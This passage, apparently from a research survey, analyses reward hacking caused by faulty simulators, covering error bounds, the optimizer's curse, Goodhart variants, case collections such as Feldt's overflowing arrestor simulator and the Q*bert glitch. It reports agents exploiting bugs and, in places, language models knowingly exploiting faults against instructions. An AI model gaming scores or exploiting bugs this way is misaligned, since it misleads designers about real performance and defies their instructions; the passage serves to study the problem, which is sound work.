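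Small physics errors need a finer correction because they make some outcomes too likely or too rare rather than impossible. One can multiply the reward at each step by the product of the ratios P(s′ | s, a) / P′(s′ | s, a) for all the steps so far. If the software can produce every outcome that the intended game can, the average weighted return in the software equals J(π).

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever two sets of dynamics rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, some second reward function disagrees with R about that pair within a single environment. The paper also gives a reward error that no dynamics error can reproduce, so the translation doesn't always work in reverse. Suppose one reward function rewards pressing left and another rewards pressing right, whatever the state. They rank "always press left" and "always press right" in opposite orders, but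 changing where the actions lead doesn't change the reward either function gives.

Whether a reward is correct therefore depends on where the programmer draws the boundary between the world and the score. The notation can also move that boundary. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) follows the common practice of averaging the reward over next states, so that it depends only on the state and action. Suppose that opening a chest should yield a 10-point gem 10% of the time, but a bug raises this to 50%. The rule "10 points per gem" is still correct, but the averaged reward for opening the chest is 5 when it should be 1, so the bug looks like a reward error.

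The reward is still correct in the narrow sense that the software returned what the programmed rule gives for its current state, which anyone with the code can check. Whenever an exploit causes a loss, the reward is incorrect in the wider sense, because maximizing it in this software does not produce what the designer wanted. The narrow sense is still the useful one for repairs, because writing R* requires listing what the intended game cannot do, and a programmer who could do that could usually correct the code directly. The exception is software that researchers want to leave unchanged. The detector that Mhammedi and Cohan wrote for the middle-room bug in Montezuma's Revenge works much like R* for a single bug.

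### How much a small error can cost

Every simulator is wrong somewhere, so it would help to know how much loss a given error can cause. The standard result is the simulation lemma, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes as comparing the value of one policy in two environments. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the software sends to the wrong next state, over all states and actions. For every policy π, the original lemma gives

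|J′(π) − J(π)| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove a smaller limit:

|J′(π) − J(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

They also use the three-part split above to show that a policy optimized in the wrong environment loses at most twice this amount. The table gives the limits for γ = 0.99, where the largest possible return is 100.

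| Probability misplaced per step (δ) | Original limit | Lobel and Parr's limit | Limit on the trained policy's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 | 99.5 |
| 5% | 495 | 83.2 | 166.4 |

A limit above 100 is uninformative. The original proof adds another δ of misplaced probability at every step, so over a long horizon the total exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the two environments share. At least 1 − δ of this overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − δ)^k remains after k steps. No general formula can improve on theirs, because they construct a pair of environments that reaches the limit exactly. In one, the agent earns 1 at every step forever, and in the other it enters a worthless state with probability δ. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress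 has to come from how researchers train simulators, not from sharper analysis.

These limits are useful for small errors but not for an outright bug. In a deterministic game, the software goes to the wrong state every time the bug triggers, so δ is 1 there. The lemma uses the largest error anywhere, so its limit rises to 99 out of 100 even if the rest of the game is flawless.

A designer could instead ask how far ahead an agent can look before the error becomes dangerous. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* answers this for a tolerance ε. Two sets of dynamics are ε-exploitable if some policy beats another by more than ε in the software and loses to it by more than ε in the intended game. No such pair exists as long as 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of future steps that matter, is at most

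H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If ε = 1, which is the most an agent can earn in one step, the horizon can be about 33 steps with an error of 0.1%, but only two steps with a bug for which δ = 1.

Physics engines need a different measure because the lemma considers only whether the two environments lead to the same state. A foot one micrometre too low counts as a different state, so δ is 1 almost everywhere. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a version for deterministic dynamics that uses distances. When the two environments share a reward rule, the difference in return is at most a constant times the largest one-step error. This bound requires γL < 1, where L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply a small difference between two states, including the effect of the policy's reaction to it. At γ = 0.99, L has to stay below about 1.01. Contact easily breaks this condition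 because its forces change abruptly.

#### Why a small average error is no assurance

Researchers who test a simulator usually measure its average error over some sample of play. There is a lemma for averages too, but it averages over the states that the policy in question visits. In the form given by *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023),

|J′(π) − J(π)| ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)² × (average error where π goes in the simulator)

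Suppose an ordinary policy triggers a bug once in a million steps. Its limit is then 0.02 points out of 100, and the simulator looks nearly perfect. In the same simulator, a policy that triggers the bug on every second step has an average error of one half. Its limit is 9,900 points, which rules out nothing because the maximum is 100. Training favours the second policy if the bug increases reward.

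In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), as with the robot world models, a learned model's predictions became less accurate as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. *Goal-Aware Prediction* (2020) added noise to a learned model's predictions in a simple navigation task. Noise on good routes sharply reduced performance, but noise on bad routes had almost no effect. An error about a bad plan matters only if it is large enough to make that plan look best. In the cube game, stepping on and off one cube would score 475 points less than colouring them all without the bug, so the bug had to add more than 475 points to make it the better policy.

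### When the Q*bert glitch is worth attempting

As with randomized physics, an unreliable exploit has a higher expected return than the alternative once its success rate exceeds (N − F) / (E − F). The next-best Q*bert run averaged N = 16,673. If a successful episode with the glitch scores E = 960,000 and a failed one F = 10,000, which fits the mean in the Freiburg tests, the glitch policy overtakes that run when it succeeds in more than 6,673 / 950,000 of episodes, or about 0.7%. Assuming 970,000 for a success and 6,000 for a failure would raise this to 1.1%. The policy's actual success rate was 27%, far above both thresholds. Under the first assumption, a maximizer of expected return should prefer the glitch policy to the next-best run even if it failed 99 times out of 100.

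This calculation assumes a perfect maximizer, but the Freiburg search ranked each offspring by a single episode. An offspring whose glitch worked once in 140 attempts would therefore usually have ranked no higher than it would have through ordinary play alone.

An agent has to encounter a bug before it can learn to use it. If each episode has an independent chance p of triggering the bug, the chance of encountering it at least once in N episodes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a bug that occurs once in a million episodes on average, this is 63% after one million episodes, 95% after three million and 99.995% after ten million. *Back to Basics* reports up to thousands of updates per training run. At 798 episodes per update, 2,000 updates would be about 1.6 million episodes, which would give an 80% chance of encountering such a bug.

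In practice p varies with the current policy. An agent that cannot finish the first level of Q*bert will never reach the blinking pyramid, however long it trains. In Seaquest, most of the Freiburg runs settled at the bottom of the sea, so they would have missed any bug near the surface. The interface can also make a bug impossible to trigger. The Freiburg agents held each action for four frames, so they could not have triggered a bug that needs a button press lasting exactly one frame.

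An agent that encounters a bug may still never learn to use it. The extra reward has to outweigh what the agent gives up, after allowing for failed attempts, and it has to affect what the algorithm learns. Discounting can make a distant reward too small to do so. Suppose a glitch gives 40 points a step for a very long time but begins 1,000 steps from now. At γ = 0.99, it is worth about 4,000 points when it begins but less than a fifth of a point now, so it would hardly affect the agent's early play. An agent that got there anyway could still learn to trigger the glitch once it was close. The Freiburg search compared undiscounted totals, so distant rewards counted in full. It also didn't clip rewards. Some researchers do, for example by counting any gain as 1 point. A single huge bonus then counts no more than a small one, but clipping does little against a glitch that gives small bonuses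 thousands of times.

### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the highest of several uncertain estimates leads to disappointment on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*, a paper on business decisions. In their simplest example, three projects are all truly worth zero, and each estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that project is disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 1,000 such projects, the average disappointment would be about 3.2.

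The effect shrinks when one option is clearly better, but more slowly than the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation model. The corrected expected disappointment is 0.54 instead of 0.22 when the true values are one unit apart, and 0.07 instead of zero when they are three units apart.

Robot researchers meet the same problem when they train in simulators whose masses and friction they have drawn at random. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define the simulation optimization bias as

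E[max Ĵₙ(π)] − max E[J(π, ξ)]

Here ξ is one simulator's physical settings, J(π, ξ) is the return of policy π in that simulator, and Ĵₙ(π) is the policy's average return over n sampled simulators. The first term is the best policy's apparent score in the sample, and the second is the best score achievable over all simulators. The bias is never negative, because a policy chosen for a particular sample can exploit that sample's peculiarities.

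Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a person who must set a catapult without knowing whether they are on Mars or Venus. A simpler version has three settings. The first scores 10 on Mars and 0 on Venus, the second does the reverse, and the third scores 6 on both. If the planets are equally likely, the best achievable average is 6. Somebody who trains on one sampled planet finds a setting that scores 10 there, which overstates the best achievable average by 4. This bias averages 2 with two samples and 1.25 with four. Muratore and colleagues use an estimate of the gap to decide when to stop training. Their policies for balancing a ball and a pole worked on real equipment without further training.

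With enough samples, the bias as defined goes to zero even if all the simulated catapults share a programming error, but the chosen setting can still depend on that error. An estimate that was high by luck will probably drop in a fresh test, whereas a bug can raise the score again in the same software.

The curse also applies to bugs. A policy's return in the software is J′(π) = J(π) + e(π), where J(π) is its return without the software's faults and e(π) is the total effect of those faults. Some faults raise the return and others lower it. An optimizer that picks the highest J′ favours policies with a large positive e, so the trained policy's score can be too high even if the faults have no overall tendency to raise returns. Smith and Winkler propose using Bayesian methods to pull every estimate towards a prior expectation. That works when an analyst knows roughly how large the errors are,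 but a designer doesn't know this about an undiscovered bug.

### Which kind of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens. For a game, the measure M is the return in the software and the goal G is the return in the intended game.

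- **Regressional:** M equals G plus noise, so selecting a high M also selects lucky noise. This is the optimizer's curse, and it suits the small errors that a physics engine makes at every step.
- **Extremal:** M tracks G over the ordinary range, but the relationship changes at extreme values. One cause is a change of regime, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit.
- **Causal:** somebody intervenes in a way that breaks the link between M and G. A teacher who alters test scores raises the measure without teaching anything, and an agent that writes to the score counter does the same.
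- **Adversarial:** another actor with different goals exploits the measure.

The Q*bert glitch fits the extremal mechanism best. Among policies that score up to a few tens of thousands, a higher score means better play, but a score near a million means the level has failed to end. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that the extremal mechanism is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because it involves a sharp change as optimization gets stronger. A designer who compared a hundred ordinary Q*bert policies would have found that score matched skill perfectly.

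The adversarial category could plausibly apply too. It includes the "cobra effect", named after a story about colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, an agent responding to an incentive finds and changes a factor that affects the measure but that the regulator had treated as constant. Here the bug is that factor and the reward is the incentive. The category applies if the trained policy counts as a separate actor. That seems forced for the Freiburg network, which was only produced by repeated selection by score, but it is reasonable for a language model whose written reasoning shows it identifying a bug and then deciding to use it.

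El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the harm from over-optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. They call the law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful, and long tails make harm more likely. Scoring glitches have long tails, since most policies gain nothing from them and a few gain a hundred times a normal score. If one policy in a thousand uses a million-point glitch and the others differ by a few thousand points of skill, the policy with the glitch always scores highest.

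### Do the "unhackable reward" results apply?

Skalse and colleagues ask when a designer can safely optimize a proxy, a reward function that stands in for the true one. They call two reward functions hackable if one policy scores higher than another under the first function but lower under the second. In their example, a person wants three rooms cleaned and values them equally, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. Cleaning just the attic then earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, but less true reward.

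Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains at least one policy along with every policy made by slightly changing its action probabilities. If two reward functions each distinguish between some policies in such a set, they either rank all the policies identically or rank some pair in opposite orders. No simplified proxy is therefore safe on such a set, though safe simplifications do exist for finite sets of policies.

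These results compare two reward functions in one fixed environment. As stated, they do not cover a simulator bug, which involves one reward function and two environments, the intended one and the one with the bug. If the reward rule is exactly what the designer wants, the proxy and the true reward are the same function, which counts as unhackable. This is true of the cube game, yet its agent still ends up on the faulty cube. Skalse and colleagues cite the cartwheeling cheetah among their motivating examples, but its simulator overflow would also fall outside the theorem.

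The theorem applies after the rewriting above because R and R* are then two reward functions in the same faulty software, provided that the state records whether a glitch has happened. If they don't rank all policies identically, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the corresponding result for dynamics without this rewriting. The proof is based on how the return changes under slight adjustments to a policy. If some adjustment raises the return in one environment and lowers it in the other, the policies before and after it form the pair. If no policy has such an adjustment, the two returns always rise together, and the environments rank all policies alike.

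For finite lists of policies, the guarantees are weaker for simulators than for rewards. The paper first fixes a small gap in the theorem of Skalse and colleagues by adding a condition on how the policies differ. It then gives a task with two states and three policies for which no safe but different simulator exists, because every set of dynamics ranks the three policies in the same order. It is not known whether any simple condition guarantees a safe approximation.

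Both theorems are about the existence of a disagreement, so a tiny one between two bad policies counts the same as a million-point glitch, and neither theorem shows that training will find either. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, is closer to what a designer would worry about. Under this definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and hacking occurs only when optimizing the proxy gives a worse true return than the reference policy does.

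One can apply this definition to dynamics by comparing J(t) with the intended return of an ordinary player. In the cube game, a player who colours ten cubes earns 250 points and the exploiting agent would earn 25, so the agent's behaviour counts. It would not count if the agent coloured all the cubes before using the bug. The correlation requirement offers little protection here, because if ordinary players never trigger the bug, the software's score and the intended score are perfectly correlated across all their play.

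## Collections of cases and the competing readings of them

Theorems can show that a bug lets a bad policy outscore a good one, but not how often training finds such a policy. Writers who think this happens often usually point to collections of cases. The two best-known collections have nearly a hundred entries between them, but many cases appear in both.

### Who gathered the cases, and how

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories about evolutionary algorithms, which improve programs or designs by copying the best ones with random changes. The organizers asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so most of the stories are first-hand. The co-authors include Sims and two of the three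 Freiburg researchers who ran the Q*bert experiment.

The other collection is a public spreadsheet of examples of specification gaming, kept by Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind. Specification gaming means satisfying the literal terms of a task without achieving what the designer wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, explain that the spreadsheet combines older lists with contributions from other researchers, and that anyone can propose an entry through an online form. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a forum discussion of the list, mentions that public attention had brought in new submissions, so the number of entries depends partly on how many people have heard of the list.

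### How many cases involve faulty software

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the spreadsheet, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021. From their descriptions, 19 appear to involve a fault in a game, an emulator or a physics simulator. Four more are hard to classify, including one in which a robot arm moved a block to its target by moving the table. Most of the rest involve badly chosen rewards, such as the one in the boat-racing game CoastRunners.

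The 19 include the returning key in Montezuma's Revenge, which was probably not a bug, as noted in the spreadsheet. They exclude the Q*bert agent that jumps off the pyramid with Coily, because the spreadsheet still lists the agent as earning an extra life. Lehman and colleagues instead call this a known bug in which the game does not count the death, which is consistent with reports from players of the cartridge. Correcting both entries leaves the total at 19.

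Only five of the 19 cases come from reinforcement learning in the usual sense. Eleven come from evolutionary algorithms and two from search programs. The last is about overpowered weapons in the commercial game *Elite Dangerous*. According to its description, which doesn't mention any training, a networking fault was the cause.

Lehman and colleagues describe nine exploits of faulty software, counting each trick separately even when the same creatures used more than one. All nine are also in the spreadsheet, so the two collections don't confirm each other.

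### What the collections leave out

The spreadsheet lists each entry's description, video, original source and the person who suggested it, but not the number of training runs or whether anyone repeated the result. Its sixty-two entries could come from six thousand experiments or six million. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise in digital evolution is "common, rather than a rare exception", but their method can't establish this because they didn't ask how many projects had produced no surprises. They do suggest a survey of how often researchers are surprised.

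Many cases are never published, because what counts as surprising is subjective, the behaviour often has nothing to do with the research question, and papers usually describe only the final, successful experiments. The true number of exploits is therefore probably much larger than the number in published collections.

Bugs that hurt the agent are easier to overlook. Lehman and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm whose training took five times as long as before. A change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor, and the arm had learned to turn by whipping its elbow around. The spreadsheet doesn't include this case.

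The lists also cannot show whether exploits are becoming more common. Ten of the 19 entries are dated 2018 to 2021, but the collectors were asking for examples and the field was growing in those years. One of the ten is a program from a 1997 student contest, which the spreadsheet dates to 2018 because Lehman and colleagues published the story that year.

### The aircraft that landed too well

In one of the older cases, from 1997, the computer scientist Robert Feldt tried to evolve programs to control the brakes of a system that stops landing aircraft with a cable. According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The evolutionary algorithm seemed to have no bugs, so the physics simulator seemed the likely cause. The programs created a force too large for the computer to store, and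 the stored number rolled over to zero. A force of zero puts no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, so a disastrous landing received a perfect score.

A computer that stores whole numbers in 16 bits can count to 65,535, so it records 65,536 as 0 and 65,600 as 64, just as a five-digit mileage counter rolls over after 99,999. Lehman and colleagues call the fault a floating-point overflow, but numbers in the usual floating-point format become "infinity" when they grow too large, instead of rolling over. The simulator therefore probably used a whole number somewhere in the calculation.

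Feldt (1998), in *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, describes the task in detail, although it places the system on a runway and Lehman and colleagues place it on an aircraft carrier. The planes weighed 4,000 to 25,000 kilograms and arrived at 30 to 100 metres per second. After every 10 metres of cable, the program chose a new brake pressure, based on how much cable had run out and how fast its drums were turning. It had to meet four limits:

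- The plane had to stop within 335 metres.
- The force in the cable could not exceed 360 kilonewtons.
- The pilot could not experience more than 2.8 times the force of gravity.
- The force on the plane's hook had to stay below a structural limit that depended on the plane's mass and speed.

A program received penalties for breaking these limits, and a perfect program had a total penalty of zero. The first limit ensures enough braking, and the others prevent too much. The fastest heavy planes had 88.1 million joules of energy, so stopping one within 335 metres takes an average force of at least 263 kilonewtons.

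This makes the overflow story harder to understand. If the force had been zero throughout, the plane would have run past the 335-metre limit and received a large penalty. Perhaps the force value overflowed only at some moments, or the earlier version of the task scored landings differently. Or the simulator may have slowed the plane with the correct force but recorded the wrong one when it measured stress. The error would then have affected the plane's score but not its motion, so the case would not belong with the Q*bert glitch.

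The spreadsheet lists the 1998 paper as the original source, but the paper doesn't mention the overflow. It does warn that the software for evaluating programs must be error-free, because every evolved program depends on it. The account of the overflow comes from the 2018 collection, which Feldt co-wrote about twenty years after the event.

The task looked easy in Feldt's suspicious early results, when the simulator was miscalculating the force. The published results are very different. Eighty runs, each with 1,000 programs over 200 generations, produced controllers that passed between 64% and 96% of 10,000 test landings. In the doctoral thesis *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability*, Feldt (2002) concludes that the task was too hard for the algorithm.

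Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, analyses 400 controllers, none of which exceeded the limit on the cable, and suggests that a weaker and cheaper cable might be enough. An engineer who knew about the earlier overflow would want to check the force calculation first, because a force that has rolled over to zero also stays under the limit. The overflow was probably gone by then, because many of these controllers did exceed the limits for the pilot and the hook.

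### The simulator as part of the specification

Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task specification, along with the reward. On this view, someone who trains a robot in a faulty simulator has specified the wrong task, just like someone who writes a poor reward function. Their example is a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that the underlying problem "isn't the bug itself but a failure of abstraction". The designer had assumed something false about the simulated physics, probably without thinking about it.

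*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presents a set of small test tasks from DeepMind, each with a hidden performance function that measures whether the agent does what its designers intended. If the observed reward doesn't match this function, the task has a specification problem. By this definition, the Q*bert glitch is a specification problem if the designers wanted the agent to progress through the levels, but not if they only wanted a high score.

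One objection is that this makes the category too broad to be useful. A programmer needs to know whether to change the reward or the game, and can't tell which from the label "misspecified". Krakovna and colleagues could reply that they are interested in whether an agent could correct its designer's false assumptions rather than exploit them. The choice of label is also partly a matter of convention, since one can usually rewrite faulty dynamics as a faulty reward. The disagreement matters in practice only if it leads people to different remedies.

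### Repairing the world and keeping the reward

Researchers who find an exploit often treat the reward as correct and the simulator as faulty, so they fix the simulator. Consistent with this view, Lehman and colleagues put most exploits of faulty software under "unintended debugging", separate from badly chosen objectives, and note that such exploits can help researchers improve a simulator.

In one of these stories, researchers evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the steps so long that their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected contact. The simulator then pushed the cells out, and the robots vibrated across the floor. The researchers fixed this by adding damping at the ground, requiring larger bodies and adjusting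 the time steps, without needing to change the reward for moving quickly.

Repairs don't always end the problem. The computer scientist William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy model allowed. They corrected the model and ran the search again, and it found arrangements that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues list this case under badly chosen objectives, because the search used the energy model as its score. The model also described the physics, so an error in the physics was also an error in the reward.

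Whether repairs succeed depends on the number of bugs and how often a repair creates a new one. If a simulator has n exploitable bugs, and each repair introduces another with probability q, programmers will need n / (1 − q) repairs on average. For ten bugs, that is 12.5 repairs at q = 0.2 but 100 at q = 0.9. If each repair creates at least one new bug on average, the work never ends. A stronger optimizer may also increase n, because it can reach bugs that weaker ones couldn't.

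Besides the soft robot case, Lehman and colleagues report successful repairs to Sims's simulator and to a video game in which robots had learned to wiggle up vertical walls. These repairs are encouraging, but they mean only that researchers saw no further exploits before they stopped looking. Others could have appeared later, as in hide-and-seek, where box surfing appeared 270 million games after the previous new strategy.

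Engineers can't repair a fault they don't know about, which limits this approach even where it works. The first exploit in a simulator usually does little harm and reveals what needs repair, but an exploit in a payment system could cost money before anyone noticed. The case for relying on repairs is therefore strongest for software that researchers use only for training.

### Glitches as valid solutions

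Speedrunners compete to finish video games as quickly as possible, and many use glitches to skip parts of a game. Other players generally admire this, and many speedrunning communities rank runs with and without glitches separately. By analogy, an agent that uses a glitch could be playing the implemented game well.

Krakovna and colleagues accept this view for research on learning algorithms. They write that if the aim is to find out whether an algorithm can achieve a given objective, it doesn't matter whether it used a loophole, and specification gaming is "a good sign". They place such exploits on the same spectrum as a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that surprised experts and was pivotal in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. They say there is no objective way to separate the two kinds of surprise.

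Lehman and colleagues define creativity as producing something original and effective, but they discuss solutions they consider legitimate separately from those that exploit bugs. In one of the legitimate cases, researchers wanted the fastest gait for a simulated six-legged robot at every combination of foot contact. They assumed that it couldn't walk with no feet on the ground, but it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

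Some cases are hard to classify. In the 1997 student contest, programs played a version of tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One evolved player made moves extremely far from the existing pieces. Its opponents expanded their stored boards to include the new position, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. A distant move is arguably legal on an infinite board. The win was fair if the contest was meant to test whether programs could cope with any opponent, but worthless as a measure of skill at getting five in a row.

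The same problem affects research on algorithms, where Krakovna and colleagues consider loopholes unimportant. According to Lehman and colleagues, the Q*bert glitch raised the record from about 24,000 to nearly a million. In a table of records, this one bug would make the Freiburg method look forty times better than its rivals. Researchers could avoid this by reporting scores with and without glitches, as speedrunners do, but they would first have to notice the glitches.

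The analogy with speedrunners also assumes that the player knows what a glitch is. A speedrunner knows the ordinary route and enters a category that allows glitches. The Q*bert network had no way to represent the difference between ordinary play and a glitch. Some language models identify a bug and exploit it anyway, but in several experiments they did so against instructions, which makes them more like players who use glitches in a glitchless category.

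### A warning about stronger optimizers

Krakovna and colleagues expect specification gaming to become a harder problem as AI systems improve, because a better algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss. A small mistake in the specification could therefore be harmless for years before it mattered. They also respond to the objection that simulator bugs are irrelevant in the real world, using the example of a traffic system. Its designers might wrongly assume that the routing software has no bugs or security holes, and a sufficiently clever agent could find those flaws.

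However, many of the known exploits came from very weak optimizers. The programs in Feldt's 1998 paper averaged about 100 elements, and the controller that made fireballs vanish in the learned version of Doom was also tiny. These cases provide little direct evidence for the warning, which is about faults that weak optimizers can't find, but they don't contradict it.

Measurements disagree on whether more capable agents exploit flaws more. In the experiments by Pan and colleagues, larger networks generally did worse on the true objective, but the flaws were in the rewards rather than the simulators. In Gray Swan's tests of language-model agents, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models, had the lowest cheating rate.

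These results can be consistent because an exploit requires an agent both to find a fault and to use it. Suppose a weak model finds a fault in 10% of runs and uses it half the time, which gives an exploitation rate of 5%. A stronger model finds it in 90% of runs but, because of its training, uses it only 1% of the time, which gives a rate of 0.9%. Counting only exploits would hide the fact that the stronger model finds the fault nine times as often. A better test would measure the two rates separately, for example by also asking models to report any faults they noticed.

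Nothing in an evolutionary search discourages exploiting a fault, so the warning applies most directly to systems that select only for score. How far it applies to language models also depends on whether their training against cheating still works when the fault is unfamiliar and the possible gain is large.

### What the training reinforced

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against inferring that an agent wants reward because it earns a lot of it. This would include an agent that collects a million points from a glitch. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it earns a lot of reward and also reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating a pizza than eat the pizza. Most agents that exploit bugs have never faced a choice like this.

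Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever led to it during training, and that the agent need not come to pursue reward for its own sake. Turner limits this claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which make successful actions more likely without predicting their consequences. PPO, which trained the hide-and-seek agents, is one of these methods. On this reading, a seeker surfs because training strengthened the steps involved, and its surfing is weak evidence of what it would do in a different game.

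The Freiburg search was not a policy-gradient method, but a similar argument applies to it. The finished network receives screen images and no reward. If a programmer changed the game so that the blinking pyramid looked the same but no longer gave points, the network would keep jumping from cube to cube, unless the unchanged score on the screen affected its behavior. Turner's argument doesn't cover the planner behind the cartwheeling cheetah, which aims at reward by design because it chooses actions by their predicted reward. If its reward formula began to penalize speed, it would plan slower movements without further training.

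An agent's motives matter for predicting which bugs it will exploit. An agent that only repeats reinforced movements will exploit the bugs it met in training, and perhaps similar ones, while an agent that pursues reward may look for new ones. The kind of agent can't be identified from the training method alone, because a network trained by a model-free method could in principle learn to plan towards reward.

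Evidence from language models suggests that training reinforces a general tendency to exploit, rather than just individual tricks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increased exploitation even on tasks that weren't used in training. But the tendency doesn't always carry over to new tasks. The agents in Vaid's networks that copied a cheat on one problem did not cheat on the next.

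A more direct test would give an agent two equally easy routes to the same reward, one through a bug and one through ordinary play, and repeat this with many bugs that were not in its training. An agent that can't tell bugs from the rest of the game should show no consistent preference. A consistent preference for either route would mean that it had learned something about bugs in general.
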